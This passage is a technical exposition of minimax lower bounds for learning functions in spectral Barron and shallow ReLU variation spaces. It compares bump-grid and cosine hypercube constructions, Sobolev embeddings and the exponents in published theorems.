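In Zhou's simulations with 20 samples in one dimension and a perfect $f_0$, always applying the correction gave a mean squared error of 0.0335, the selection step reduced it to 0.0027, and learning from scratch gave 0.189. With 100 samples in 20 dimensions and r = 1, the selected predictor had an error of 1.007, slightly worse than the 0.994 of $f_0$ alone, while learning from scratch reached 0.489. The guarantee is only relative to $f_0$ and its corrected version, and both were poor here. Adding the estimator learned from scratch as a third candidate would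 probably have halved the error.

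## What a grid of Gaussian bumps costs in a shallow-network norm

The Hölder condition limits each bump almost separately, so the number of bumps hardly affects their allowed amplitude. A network norm depends on all the bumps together and grows as we add more. To use the hypercube for a class defined by such a norm, we need to know how fast the norm of $f_\omega$ grows with the number of cells per axis, $m=1/h$.

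Suppose every member of the hypercube has norm at most a constant times $A\,m^\beta$. Then all of them lie in the class when $A$ is a small multiple of $h^\beta$. This is the amplitude for a Hölder class with smoothness $\beta$, so the same bandwidth calculation gives a lower bound of a constant times $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. It remains to find the smallest valid $\beta$, which in a network class can be far larger than the number of derivatives the functions have.

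### The spectral Barron norm

A function with an integrable Fourier transform is a superposition of waves $e^{2\pi i x\cdot\xi}$ with weights $\hat f(\xi)$. The spectral Barron norm of order $s>0$, mentioned earlier for a single Gaussian, adds up the absolute weights and counts fast waves more heavily:

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal B^s}=\int_{\mathbb R^d}(1+|\xi|)^s\,|\hat f(\xi)|\,d\xi .$$

The wave $\cos(2\pi\xi\cdot x)$ has norm $(1+|\xi|)^s$, so a function of norm 1 can contain a high-frequency wave only at a small amplitude. For functions on the cube, Ma and Yang take the smallest norm among all extensions to $\mathbb R^d$. To show that a function is in the class, it is therefore enough to bound the norm of one extension from above, such as the sum of Gaussians on all of $\mathbb R^d$.

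Barron's original version, from 1993, uses the angular frequency $\zeta=2\pi\xi$ and only the first moment. If $f(x)=\int F(\zeta)e^{i\zeta\cdot x}d\zeta$, it is

$$C_f=\int_{\mathbb R^d}|\zeta|\,|F(\zeta)|\,d\zeta .$$

Constant functions have $C_f=0$, but otherwise this norm scales like the one with $s=1$.

Each wave varies in only one direction, like the output of a hidden unit in a shallow network. A function of norm C is an average of such one-directional functions, each of size at most about C. If we draw W of them at random and average them, the squared error is of order $C^2/W$ in any dimension. This sampling argument gives the dimension-free approximation rates for these classes.

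### The variation space

For the second norm we start from the network itself. Let $\sigma_k(t)=\max(t,0)^k$ for an integer $k\ge1$, so that $\sigma_1$ is the ReLU. Consider networks

$$\sum_{i=1}^{W}a_i\,\sigma_k(w_i\cdot x-b_i),\qquad |w_i|=1,$$

with thresholds $b_i$ in a bounded interval. The variation norm of f is the smallest C such that networks of any width with $\sum_i|a_i|\le C$ can approximate f as closely as we like. Mao, Siegel and Xu (2025), in *Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU^k Neural Networks on Sobolev Spaces*, define the ReLU$^k$ variation space in this way. Fixing $|w_i|=1$ matters, because otherwise one could shrink $a_i$ and enlarge $w_i$ without changing the function.

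For ReLU networks with unrestricted inner weights, each unit contributes $|a_i||w_i|$ to the budget. Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, leads to the same quantity, because $\tfrac12(a_i^2+|w_i|^2)\ge|a_i||w_i|$ and rescaling a unit's two weights against each other gives equality. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, use this to show that training a wide enough shallow network to a global minimum with weight decay solves a fitting problem over an infinite-dimensional function space. The network needs an extra linear term, which is not penalized.

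The functions with finite shallow-network norm can be described without mentioning networks, as the functions of second-order bounded variation in the Radon domain. In one dimension, the slope of a ReLU unit jumps at its threshold, so its second derivative is a spike there, and the norm of a general function (apart from the linear part) is the total absolute mass of its second derivative. The slope of the tent $A\max(1-2|x|/h,0)$ changes by $2A/h$, $-4A/h$ and $2A/h$, so the tent's norm is $8A/h$.

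In higher dimension we need the Radon transform, which gives the integral of f over every hyperplane $\{w\cdot x=b\}$. Applying a standard filter and differentiating twice in b turns a single ReLU unit into a spike at its direction and threshold, with a mirror image at $(-w,-b)$. For a whole network, the total mass of these spikes is $\sum_i|a_i||w_i|$. Parhi and Nowak prove that the resulting space is the ReLU variation space, with an equivalent norm.

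The space contains all functions with a finite spectral Barron norm of order 2. It also contains functions that are rough in a few directions, such as a single ReLU unit, which has norm 1 in every dimension even though its gradient jumps across a hyperplane.

### One Gaussian, and the triangle inequality

Consider one Gaussian of width $\tau$, $e^{-|x|^2/(2\tau^2)}$. In angular frequency its transform F is the probability density of a random vector whose d coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance $1/\tau^2$. So Barron's norm is the mean length of that vector, which is at most its root-mean-square length:

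$$C_f=\int|\zeta|\,F(\zeta)\,d\zeta\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt d}{\tau}.$$

The bound is close to the mean length. For $d=10$, the mean length is $3.08/\tau$ and the bound is $3.16/\tau$. Moving the Gaussian to another centre changes only the phase of F, so the same bound holds for every centre.

The bumps on the grid have $\tau=h/4$, and one of height A has norm at most $4\sqrt d\,A\,m$. There are $m^d$ of them, and the triangle inequality gives

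$$C_{f_\omega}\ \le\ 4\sqrt d\;A\,m^{d+1}.$$

With this count $\beta=d+1$, and the lower bound is of order

$$n^{-(2d+2)/(3d+2)} .$$

The triangle inequality gives the same exponent for the ReLU variation norm. Stretching the input by a factor m multiplies $\sigma_k$ by $m^k$, so a bump of width h has norm of order $A\,m^k$. The grid has $m^d$ bumps, so its norm is at most of order $A\,m^{k+d}$, which is $A\,m^{d+1}$ for ReLU ($k=1$).

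The bound is valid because an amplitude smaller than necessary still keeps every function in the class. But it is weak, since for $d=10$ it implies only that the minimax risk cannot fall faster than $n^{-0.69}$.

The loss comes from ignoring phases in the triangle inequality, which is an equality only if the transforms of all the bumps have the same phase at every frequency. A bump centred at $x_j$ contributes the phase $e^{-2\pi i x_j\cdot\xi}$, and at most frequencies the transforms of different bumps partly cancel. A sum of $M$ unit vectors with unrelated phases has length around $\sqrt M$, not $M$.

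### A better count for the spectral norm

We can turn this cancellation into a bound that holds for every string $\omega$, in four steps.

**Rescale.** Write $f_\omega(x)=A\,g(mx)$, where

$$g(y)=\sum_j\omega_j K(y-c_j),\qquad c_j=m\,x_j .$$

The function g is a sum of bumps of unit scale, one for each unit cell of the large cube $[0,m]^d$. Its transform satisfies $\hat f_\omega(\xi)=A\,m^{-d}\,\hat g(\xi/m)$, and the substitution $\xi=m\eta$ gives

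$$\|f_\omega\|_{\mathcal B^s}=A\int(1+m|\eta|)^s|\hat g(\eta)|\,d\eta\ \le\ A\,m^s\int(1+|\eta|)^s|\hat g(\eta)|\,d\eta .$$

**Apply Cauchy-Schwarz.** Choose an integer t larger than $s+d/2$, multiply and divide by $(1+|\eta|)^{t}$, and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$\int(1+|\eta|)^s|\hat g|\,d\eta\ \le\ \Big(\int(1+|\eta|)^{-2(t-s)}d\eta\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\int(1+|\eta|)^{2t}|\hat g|^2d\eta\Big)^{1/2}.$$

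The first integral is finite because $2(t-s)>d$, and it does not depend on m or $\omega$.

The last factor is the Sobolev norm of g of order t. By Plancherel's theorem, its square is at most a constant times the sum of $\|\partial^\alpha g\|^2$ over all partial derivatives of order at most t. Here t should be an integer so that these are ordinary derivatives, which at each point depend only on the function near that point. If K vanishes outside its cell, derivatives of different bumps therefore never overlap, and $\|\partial^\alpha g\|^2$ is exactly the number of bumps present times $\|\partial^\alpha K\|^2$. Derivatives of Gaussian bumps do overlap, but the overlaps decay so quickly with distance that they change only the constant. In both cases the squared Sobolev norm is at most a constant times $m^d$, so the norm is at most of order $m^{d/2}$.

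**Combine.** For a constant c that depends on d, s and the bump,

$$\|f_\omega\|_{\mathcal B^s}\ \le\ c\,A\,m^{s+d/2}.$$

So $\beta=s+d/2$. Taking A to be a small enough multiple of $h^{s+d/2}$ puts the whole hypercube in the unit ball, and Assouad's lemma with $h$ of order $n^{-1/(2d+2s)}$ yields

$$R_n\ \ge\ c'\,n^{-(d+2s)/(2d+2s)} .$$

We rescale before applying Cauchy-Schwarz. Applied directly to $f_\omega$, it would give a bound of $A\,m^t$ from the Sobolev norm of order $t$, with $t$ strictly above $s+d/2$, and the lower bound would decay slightly too fast. After rescaling, $t$ affects only the constant. The exponent $s+d/2$ also appears in an embedding theorem that Ma and Yang quote, which places a Besov space of that smoothness inside the spectral Barron space.

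The bound has no logarithmic factors. Ma and Yang's published lower bound has $n(\log n)^{1+2s/d}$ in place of $n$, raised to the same power. For $d=10$, $s=1$ and a million samples, their bound is 5.6 times smaller, ignoring constants.

The order $\sqrt M$ can't be improved, at least for the norm on $\mathbb R^d$. If the digits of $\omega$ are fair coin flips, each bump has a random sign in the difference between $f_\omega$ and the function that has exactly the other bumps. At every frequency, the sum of $M$ phases with random signs has average absolute value at least $\sqrt{M/2}$, by Khinchine's inequality. The norms of the two functions therefore add up to at least $\sqrt{M/2}$ times the norm of one bump on average. Both functions have the same distribution, so a member of the hypercube has on average at least $0.35\sqrt M$ times the norm of one bump. The norm on the cube might be smaller,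 because another extension might have a smaller norm. It can't be smaller by a power of $m$ for all members at once, because that would allow a larger amplitude and contradict Ma and Yang's proof that deep networks attain this rate up to logarithms.

### The constant for Gaussian bumps

A variant of this argument avoids Sobolev norms. In *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, García and Petersen (2025) cut frequency space into cubes, apply Cauchy-Schwarz on each, and use Parseval's identity for the sum of phases. Their bumps are smooth and compactly supported, and they leave the constant implicit. For Gaussian bumps and Barron's norm, the constant can be made explicit.

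Let $S(\eta)=\sum_j\omega_je^{-2\pi ic_j\cdot\eta}$, so that $\hat g=\hat K\,S$. The centres $c_j$ differ from one another by integer vectors. The function $|S|$ therefore repeats with period 1 in every coordinate, and the integral of $|S|^2$ over the unit cube is N, the number of bumps present. Folding all of frequency space onto the unit cube gives

$$C_{f_\omega}=A\,m\int_{[0,1]^d}P(\eta)\,|S(\eta)|\,d\eta,\qquad P(\eta)=\sum_{l\in\mathbb Z^d}2\pi|\eta+l|\,\hat K(\eta+l),$$

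and by Cauchy-Schwarz this is at most $A\,m\,\|P\|\sqrt N$, where $\|P\|$ is the $L^2$ norm on the unit cube.

To bound $\|P\|$, apply Cauchy-Schwarz to the sum over l:

$$P(\eta)^2\le\Big(\sum_l\hat K(\eta+l)\Big)\Big(\sum_l4\pi^2|\eta+l|^2\hat K(\eta+l)\Big).$$

For $K(u)=e^{-8|u|^2}$, Poisson's summation formula shows that the first factor is at most $(1+2e^{-8}+\dots)^d\approx1.0007^d$. The integral of the second factor over the unit cube is the integral of $4\pi^2|\eta|^2\hat K(\eta)$ over $\mathbb R^d$. That is minus the Laplacian of K at the origin, which is $16d$. Altogether,

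$$C_{f_\omega}\ \le\ 1.0004^d\cdot4\sqrt d\;A\,m\,\sqrt N .$$

This is the triangle-inequality bound with $N$ replaced by $\sqrt N$, apart from the first factor, which is 1.004 for $d=10$. With ten dimensions and two cells per axis there are 1,024 bumps, and this bound allows them to be 32 times taller than the triangle inequality does.

Because the constant is explicit, we can check how many samples the argument needs before it says anything new. Take $d=10$, $\sigma=1$ and the class $C_f\le1$. The balance condition $nA^2h^d\kappa=\sigma^2$, with $\kappa\approx0.0003$ for the ten-dimensional Gaussian, becomes

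$$n\approx\frac{161}{\kappa}\,m^{22}.$$

A grid with two cells per axis requires 2.3 trillion samples. At any smaller sample size the two-cell grid still gives a valid bound, but that bound stays near $4\times10^{-11}$. Below about four billion samples, Le Cam's method with two constant functions gives a better bound, $0.15\sigma^2/n$. The required $n$ is proportional to $\sigma^2/C^2$ for the class $C_f\le C$, so a larger class reaches the asymptotic regime sooner. With $C=100$, the required $n$ is 230 million. The exponent $(d+2)/(2d+2)$ is correct, but in ten dimensions the bound from a Gaussian grid does not follow that rate at ordinary sample sizes.

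### The same count for variation spaces

For ReLU$^k$ networks there is a shortcut through Sobolev spaces. A function has Sobolev smoothness $\beta$ in $L^2$ if $\int(1+|\xi|)^{2\beta}|\hat f(\xi)|^2d\xi$ is finite, and $\beta$ need not be an integer. Mao and colleagues prove that the Sobolev space of order

$$\beta=\frac{d+2k+1}{2}$$

lies inside the ReLU$^k$ variation space. They work on the unit ball, but the cube fits inside a ball after shrinking, which changes only constants.

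The reason is a short calculation in the Radon domain. Write f as an integral over all directions and thresholds,

$$f(x)=\int\!\!\int\sigma_k(w\cdot x-b)\,a(w,b)\,db\,dw,$$

up to a polynomial of degree k, which a few extra units can represent. The variation norm is then at most the integral of $|a|$, plus a bounded contribution from the polynomial. To find a, we need $k+1$ derivatives in b to turn $\sigma_k$ into a spike, and inverting the Radon transform multiplies by a further power $d-1$ of the frequency. In the variable dual to b, the Fourier transform of a therefore has size proportional to

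$$|\rho|^{k+d}\,|F(\rho w)| ,$$

where F is the transform of f in angular frequency. Now integrate the square over $\rho$ and w, and use polar coordinates, in which $d\zeta=\rho^{d-1}d\rho\,dw$. The result is a constant times

$$\int|\zeta|^{2k+d+1}\,|F(\zeta)|^2\,d\zeta ,$$

the squared Sobolev seminorm of order $(d+2k+1)/2$. Only a bounded range of thresholds matters for a bounded domain, so Cauchy-Schwarz converts this bound on the integral of $|a|^2$ into a bound on the integral of $|a|$.

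In *Sharp Sobolev Sandwich and Approximation Rates of Radon-Domain L^p Ridge Integral Spaces*, He and Tian (2026) prove that the functions with a square-integrable density a are exactly this Sobolev space. They split the space's order into $k+1$ from the activation and $(d-1)/2$ from averaging over directions.

We can now find the Sobolev norm of a hypercube member. With $f_\omega(x)=A\,g(mx)$ as before,

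$$\int(1+|\xi|)^{2\beta}|\hat f_\omega(\xi)|^2d\xi\ \le\ A^2m^{2\beta-d}\int(1+|\eta|)^{2\beta}|\hat g(\eta)|^2d\eta .$$

If $\beta$ is not an integer, we round it up in the last integral only. That integral is then at most a constant times $m^d$, by the count of bumps above. The powers $m^{-d}$ and $m^d$ cancel, and $f_\omega$ has Sobolev norm, and therefore variation norm, at most a constant times $A\,m^\beta$. The lower bound is

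$$R_n\ \ge\ c\,n^{-(d+2k+1)/(2d+2k+1)},$$

which for ReLU networks is $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$. Parhi and Nowak show that the weight-decay estimator attains this rate up to logarithms.

The exponent depends on which embedding we use. Parhi and Nowak's paper contains an older one, which places the Sobolev space of order $d+1$ inside the ReLU variation space. If we use it in the same way, the amplitude is $h^{d+1}$ and we get the same exponent as from the triangle inequality.

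The ReLU norm of a full grid is larger than $\sqrt M$ times the norm of one bump, by a factor of $m^{1/2}$. For each direction $w$, a single bump of width $h$ affects only about a fraction $h$ of the hyperplanes, while a full grid affects all of them, which gives a factor of $m$. Each hyperplane crosses about $m^{d-1}$ bumps, whose contributions partly cancel and leave a factor of about $m^{(d-1)/2}$. The product is $m^{(d+1)/2} = m^{1/2}\sqrt M$. In one dimension a hyperplane is a point and meets only one bump, so nothing cancels and the triangle inequality is exact. A row of $m$ of the tents above, each of height $A$, has total slope change $8Am^2$ on the whole line, which is $m$ times that of a single tent.

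The table compares the exponents of n in the lower bounds. The last column gives the resulting power of n for ten dimensions and a million samples, with all constants set to 1.

| Class and count | $\beta$ | Exponent | $d=1$ | $d=10$ | $d=100$ | $d=10$, $n=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Barron ($s=1$) or ReLU variation, triangle inequality | $d+1$ | $\frac{2d+2}{3d+2}$ | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.00008 |
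| Spectral Barron ($s=1$), better count | $\frac d2+1$ | $\frac{d+2}{2d+2}$ | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| ReLU variation, better count | $\frac{d+3}2$ | $\frac{d+3}{2d+3}$ | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.0004 |
| Lipschitz functions | $1$ | $\frac2{d+2}$ | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

A smaller exponent means a stronger lower bound. In high dimension, the triangle inequality would not rule out a rate close to $n^{-2/3}$, whereas the better count rules out anything faster than about $n^{-1/2}$. The exponents for the network classes do not tend to zero as $d$ grows, because the ratio $\beta/d$ tends to 1/2 with the better count.

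The functions in the hypercube are all smooth and lie in a Sobolev ball that is a small part of the variation class. He and Tian point out that this Sobolev space is also the function space of the kernel that averages products of ReLU$^k$ units over all directions and thresholds. So the bumps give no reason to prefer a trained network to a kernel method, and they give no information about the rough members of the class that vary in only one direction.

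### How sharp the embeddings are

A small Sobolev ball can determine the rate of the whole class because the two have metric entropy of the same order. Mao and colleagues compare the best accuracy with which $2^N$ functions can cover each unit ball. That accuracy is of order $N^{-1/2-(2k+1)/(2d)}$ for the ReLU$^k$ variation space and $N^{-\beta/d}$ for a Sobolev space of order $\beta$, so the two match when $\beta=(d+2k+1)/2$. At fine accuracy, an $L^2$ Sobolev ball of lower order takes more functions to cover than the variation ball does, so it cannot fit inside the variation ball, even after rescaling.

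In 2026 two papers determined how the threshold changes if we measure smoothness in $L^p$ instead of $L^2$. He and Tian study functions whose density a has a finite $L^p$ norm, for p between 1 and infinity. These functions lie between two Sobolev spaces of order

$$k+\frac{d+1}{2}\ \pm\ (d-1)\left|\frac1p-\frac12\right| .$$

Neither order can be improved, and they meet only at $p=2$.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Embeddings Between Quasi-Banach Besov Spaces and Shallow ReLU Variation Spaces*, treat p below 1 using Besov spaces, which measure smoothness scale by scale. For small p, these spaces include functions that are smooth except for a few sharp local features. When p is below 1, a function with Besov smoothness $s=k+d/p$ belongs to the variation space, under a condition on how the scales are combined.

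Rescaling a single bump shows that this threshold can't be lowered. A bump of height 1 and width $1/m$ has Besov norm of order $m^{s-d/p}$, because its volume is of order $m^{-d}$. Its variation norm is at least of order $m^k$, because its kth derivatives reach order $m^k$, while a function of variation norm 1 is an average of units whose kth derivatives are at most $k!$. If s were smaller than $k+d/p$, the variation norm would grow faster than the Besov norm as m increases, so the embedding would fail.

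This embedding does not help with a full grid. All the bumps together have Besov norm of order $A\,m^s$, and when $p<1$ the exponent $s=k+d/p$ is larger than the exponent $k+d$ from the triangle inequality. The embedding suits functions with isolated irregularities. Li and Wang apply it to the solution of a Poisson equation on a square, which is smooth except at the four corners.

Li and Wang note that at $p=2$ the condition of Mao and colleagues is half an order above the line $s=k+d/p$, and they expect their own techniques to extend to every $p>1$. The entropy comparison shows that the half order is necessary at $p=2$. For every $p$, a grid of height-1 bumps has Besov norm of order $m^s$, but some such grids must have variation norm of order at least $m^{k+(d+1)/2}$, or the variation ball would contain more well-separated functions than its entropy allows. So $s$ must be at least $k+(d+1)/2$,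 as well as at least $k+d/p$, which a single narrow bump requires. The grid's condition is the stricter one once $p$ exceeds $2d/(d+1)$, which is 1.82 in ten dimensions and 1 in one dimension, so the line cannot be the threshold beyond that value.

### Keeping bumps inside a Barron class in classification

The same membership question arises in classification, where the bumps perturb either a decision boundary or a class probability. García and Petersen assume that the boundary is the graph of a Barron function of $d-1$ variables and that the labels have no noise. They start from a flat or gently varying boundary that uses at most half of the norm budget $C$, and leave the other half for the bumps. By their count, a grid of bumps with length scale $1/M$ has norm $M^{(d+1)/2}$ times the amplitude. The exponent is $s+d/2$ from above, with $s=1$ and $d-1$ in place of $d$.

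Their rates depend on a margin exponent $\gamma$, defined so that the probability of an input falling within distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary is at most of order $\varepsilon^\gamma$. For $\gamma\ge1$ the lower bound is of order $n^{-\gamma/(\gamma+2(d-1)/(d+1))}$, and an earlier upper bound by the same pair is $n^{-\gamma/(\gamma+2)}$ up to a logarithmic factor. With $\gamma=1$ and $d=10$ the exponents are 0.38 and 0.33, and the gap between them tends to zero as $d$ grows.

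*On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* avoids having to bound the norm of the whole grid. Its class only requires that finitely many open sets cover the inputs and that shallow networks approximate the class probability on each set at a dimension-free rate. A single smooth bump meets this requirement by Barron's 1993 results. The definition does not cap the number of sets, so each bump can have its own, and the sum need not be a Barron function with a bounded norm. But the number of sets then grows with n, whereas the proof of the paper's upper bound treats it as a constant and uses a network whose width grows with it. If the number of sets is fixed, many bumps share each set, and the norm of their sum matters again.

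## Minimax rates for shallow-network classes: published theorems and rival constructions

The bump counts gave lower bounds of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ for the ReLU variation space and $n^{-(d+2s)/(2d+2s)}$ for the spectral Barron space. The main published theorems for these two classes have the same exponents. Instead of bumps, one proof uses existing metric entropy bounds and the other uses a hypercube built from waves.

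### The theorem for the ReLU variation space

Parhi and Nowak take inputs uniform on the unit ball of $\mathbb R^d$, Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and targets whose ReLU norm is at most C. The norm ignores affine functions, so the class contains all of them. For a constant c that depends on d, the lower bound is

$$R_n\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{(d+3)/(2d+3)} .$$

The proof applies the Yang-Barron method. Siegel and Xu had already shown that the metric entropy of a ball in the variation space is of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$. Solving $n\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$ gives the exponent in the minimax rate. The minimax lower bound has no logarithmic factor because the upper and lower entropy bounds match.

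Rescaling shows how the risk depends on C, which the formula does not show. If we divide every output by C, the class has radius 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2/C^2$. Multiplying the resulting bound by $C^2$ gives a factor of $C^{2d/(2d+3)}$, which also appears in the upper bound.

For the upper bound, the estimator minimises the squared error on the data over all functions with norm at most C. One of the minimisers is always a shallow ReLU network with at most $n-d-1$ hidden units plus a linear term, so 1,000 samples in ten dimensions never require more than 989 units. The analysis has three steps:

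1. A network with W units can approximate any target in the class to within a constant times $C\,W^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$ at every point of the ball.
2. Covering the class to accuracy t therefore takes about $W=(C/t)^{2d/(d+3)}$ units. Rounding their weights adds a logarithm.
3. A general theorem on least squares bounds the risk by $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ solves $\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_0^\delta (C/t)^{d/(d+3)}dt=\delta^2/\sigma$, up to constants and logarithms. The integral is of order $C^{d/(d+3)}\delta^{3/(d+3)}$, and solving for $\delta^2$ gives $C^{2d/(2d+3)}(\sigma^2/n)^{(d+3)/(2d+3)}$.

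The second step of the proof has a small gap, because the class contains arbitrarily steep affine functions and so no finite set covers it. But the least-squares theorem requires a cover only of differences that are small on the data. With that restriction, the affine part behaves like $d+1$ extra parameters and adds a negligible error of order $d\sigma^2/n$, up to a logarithm.

Weight decay gives such a minimiser only if the penalty has the right strength, which depends on $C$ and the data, and training finds a global minimum of a non-convex objective. For $d=1$ the rate is $n^{-4/5}$, which locally adaptive linear splines also achieve. Linear methods, including kernel methods, cannot achieve a rate faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ over this class.

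### The theorem for spectral Barron classes

Ma and Yang assume that the target has spectral Barron norm of order s at most 1 on the cube, for any $s>0$. Their lower bound, for uniform inputs and Gaussian noise, is

$$R_n\ \ge\ c\,\Big(n\,(\log n)^{1+2s/d}\Big)^{-(d+2s)/(2d+2s)} .$$

The upper bound allows any input distribution on the cube and noise with heavier tails than Gaussian. The estimator is least squares over sparse deep ReLU networks, with the output clipped to $[-1,1]$. With high probability its squared error is of order $n^{-(d+2s)/(2d+2s)}$ times a power of $\log n$.

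Each network adds up $N$ waves, which can be chosen to approximate any target in the class to within about $N^{-1/2-s/d}$. A subnetwork 21 units wide, with depth of order $\log^2N$, computes each wave. High frequencies would normally require large weights, but the first layers double the input repeatedly, so every weight stays bounded. Approximation and estimation error balance at about $n^{d/(2d+2s)}$ waves, which is about 530 for $d=10$, $s=1$ and a million samples.

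The theorem is informative only about the exponent. In this example, its main logarithmic factor is about 18,000, and Gaussian noise contributes another factor of about 15. With all constants set to 1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 140, while an estimator that always returns zero has error at most 1.

Depth matters for the proof because the approximation bound that Ma and Yang quote for shallow ReLU networks is weaker than the one for deep networks. For shallow networks of width $W$, the $L^2$ error is of order $W^{-t}$ up to logarithms, with $t=\tfrac12+\tfrac{2s-1}{2d+2}$ for moderate $s\ge\tfrac12$. In the example, $t$ is 0.545, compared with an exponent of 0.6 in the number of weights for deep networks. Balancing the squared shallow error against $W/n$ would give a rate of $n^{-0.52}$ instead of $n^{-0.55}$. These bounds leave open whether shallow ReLU networks can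 match the minimax rate for spectral Barron functions.

### A hypercube of cosines

The lower bound of Ma and Yang needs many well-separated functions in the unit ball. Their construction modifies one by Siegel and Xu and replaces the spatial grid with a grid of frequencies. For a cutoff $R\ge1$, let

$$S_R=\{\omega\in\mathbb Z^d:\ |\omega_i|\le R\ \text{for all } i,\ \ \omega_1>0\},$$

which has $M=R(2R+1)^{d-1}$ elements. Each frequency has its own wave,

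$$\phi_\omega(x)=(1+|\omega|)^{-s}\cos(2\pi\,\omega\cdot x).$$

**Membership.** The Fourier transform of the cosine consists of two spikes, at $\omega$ and $-\omega$, each with mass 1/2. The weight $(1+|\xi|)^s$ cancels the factor in front, so $\phi_\omega$ has norm at most 1. (A spike is not an integrable function, but the norm on the cube allows any extension. Multiplying the wave by a smooth cutoff that equals 1 on the cube turns the spikes into narrow peaks.) For a string $a$ of M zeros and ones, let

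$$f_a=\frac1M\sum_{\omega\in S_R}a_\omega\,\phi_\omega .$$

By the triangle inequality, $f_a$ has norm at most 1. The same inequality gave a very loose bound for bumps, but it is tight here because the waves all have different frequencies and cannot cancel.

**Distance.** The product of two cosines is half the sum of the cosines with frequencies $\omega+\omega'$ and $\omega-\omega'$. A cosine with a nonzero integer frequency integrates to zero over the cube. The difference $\omega-\omega'$ is nonzero for distinct waves, and the condition $\omega_1>0$ ensures that the sum is nonzero too. Without this condition the grid would contain both $\omega$ and $-\omega$, which give the same cosine. The waves are therefore orthogonal, and

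$$\|f_a-f_{a'}\|^2=\frac1{2M^2}\sum_{\omega:\,a_\omega\ne a'_\omega}(1+|\omega|)^{-2s}.$$

The Varshamov-Gilbert lemma selects a subset of the strings whose functions have pairwise squared distances at least of order $R^{-2s}/M$, that is, $R^{-2s-d}$. For $d=2$, $s=1$ and $R=10$ there are 210 waves, and the lemma keeps about 80 million functions with pairwise squared distances of at least $1.3\times10^{-6}$.

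The packing entropy at distance $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-q}$, with $q=2d/(d+2s)$. The logarithms in the theorem come from the covering bound, which the Yang-Barron method also requires. Ma and Yang cover the class with sums of $N$ waves, each with $d$ frequency coordinates and two amplitudes. Storing each number to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ digits, so the covering entropy is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-q}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The earlier formula for the loss from a loose covering bound, with $a=1$, gives exactly the power of $\log n$ in the theorem.

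To avoid the logarithms, we can give all waves the same amplitude A and apply Assouad's lemma. By orthogonality, the error splits over the M coefficients, as it split over cells for disjoint bumps. Each digit changes the function by a squared distance of $A^2/2$, so

$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac{MA^2}{8}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{nA^2}{8\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The hypercube lies in the unit ball if $A=M^{-1}(1+\sqrt d\,R)^{-s}$. Choosing $R$ so that $nA^2=2\sigma^2$ makes the bracket equal to $1/2$ and the bound equal to $M\sigma^2/(8n)$. Since $M$ is of order $R^d$ and $n$ is of order $R^{2d+2s}$, the bound is of order $n^{-(d+2s)/(2d+2s)}$, with no logarithmic factor. Bumps give the same rate.

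### Why bumps and waves agree, and when they do not

In both constructions the bound is of order $M\sigma^2/n$, where $M$ is the number of orthogonal pieces. Each piece has squared norm about $\sigma^2/n$, which makes it barely detectable from $n$ samples. The exponent of $n$ in the bound depends only on how many such pieces fit into the class at once.

If a member of the hypercube has $L^2$ norm $\delta$ and is a sum of $M$ waves of equal height with frequencies of size about $R$, each wave has a coefficient of order $\delta/\sqrt M$. The absolute coefficients add up to about $\sqrt M\,\delta$, and the spectral Barron norm is about $\sqrt M\,R^s\delta$. A grid of bumps of width $1/m$, switched on and off at random, also spreads its energy over about $m^d=M$ frequencies up to about $m$, so its norm is about $\sqrt M\,m^s\delta$. When $R$ is about $m$, both kinds of hypercube therefore have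 about the same number of pieces for the same norm. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, spreading a fixed energy equally over $M$ frequencies gives the largest possible sum of absolute coefficients.

The agreement fails when the class constrains the height of the function, as a Hölder class does, because the crests of all M cosines coincide at the origin. If every on/off combination of cosines has to satisfy the Hölder condition, the amplitude has to shrink by a further factor of M. The resulting bound has exponent $(2\beta+d)/(2\beta+2d)$. For Lipschitz functions in ten dimensions this is 0.55, while the true exponent is 0.17. Using random signs instead of on/off digits mostly fixes this. The height of a typical sum is then about $\sqrt M$ times that of one wave, up to a logarithm, and we can discard the atypical combinations before applying Fano's method.

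In the ReLU variation space, a wave with frequency $|\omega|$ has norm at most of order $|\omega|^2$, because its profile has second derivatives of that order. Adding up M such norms by the triangle inequality gives the exponent $(d+4)/(2d+4)$, slightly larger than the true $(d+3)/(2d+3)$, because it does not account for the partial cancellation on the cube between waves with similar directions. The Sobolev embedding from the last section does, and it gives the right exponent for waves as well.

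The third case is error measured in an $L^p$ norm with $p>2$. *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* treats this case for exact samples. A sum of many waves has similar $L^2$ and $L^p$ norms, but a single narrow bump has a much larger $L^p$ norm for the same $L^2$ norm. The proof therefore uses one bump at an unknown location instead of the full grid, and the optimal error is $n^{-(1/p+s/d)}$ up to logarithms. At $p=\infty$ it is of order $n^{-s/d}$, so the curse of dimensionality returns. The metric entropy has the same order for every $p$ up to a logarithm, so it does not reflect this change.

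### When the dimension is large

The dimension may matter more than exponents near 1/2 suggest, because the constants also depend on d, and neither theorem specifies how. According to *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, its dimension-free rate might hold only beyond a sample size that grows quickly with d. The paper's lower-bound proof, which uses a grid of bumps, contains the factor $8^{-(s+d/2)}$. For $d=10$ and $s=1$ that is 0.000004, and the bound on the squared error contains the square of this factor. Crude rounding of the number of cells accounts for much of the factor's small size, but a grid of bumps also has a real problem in high dimension.

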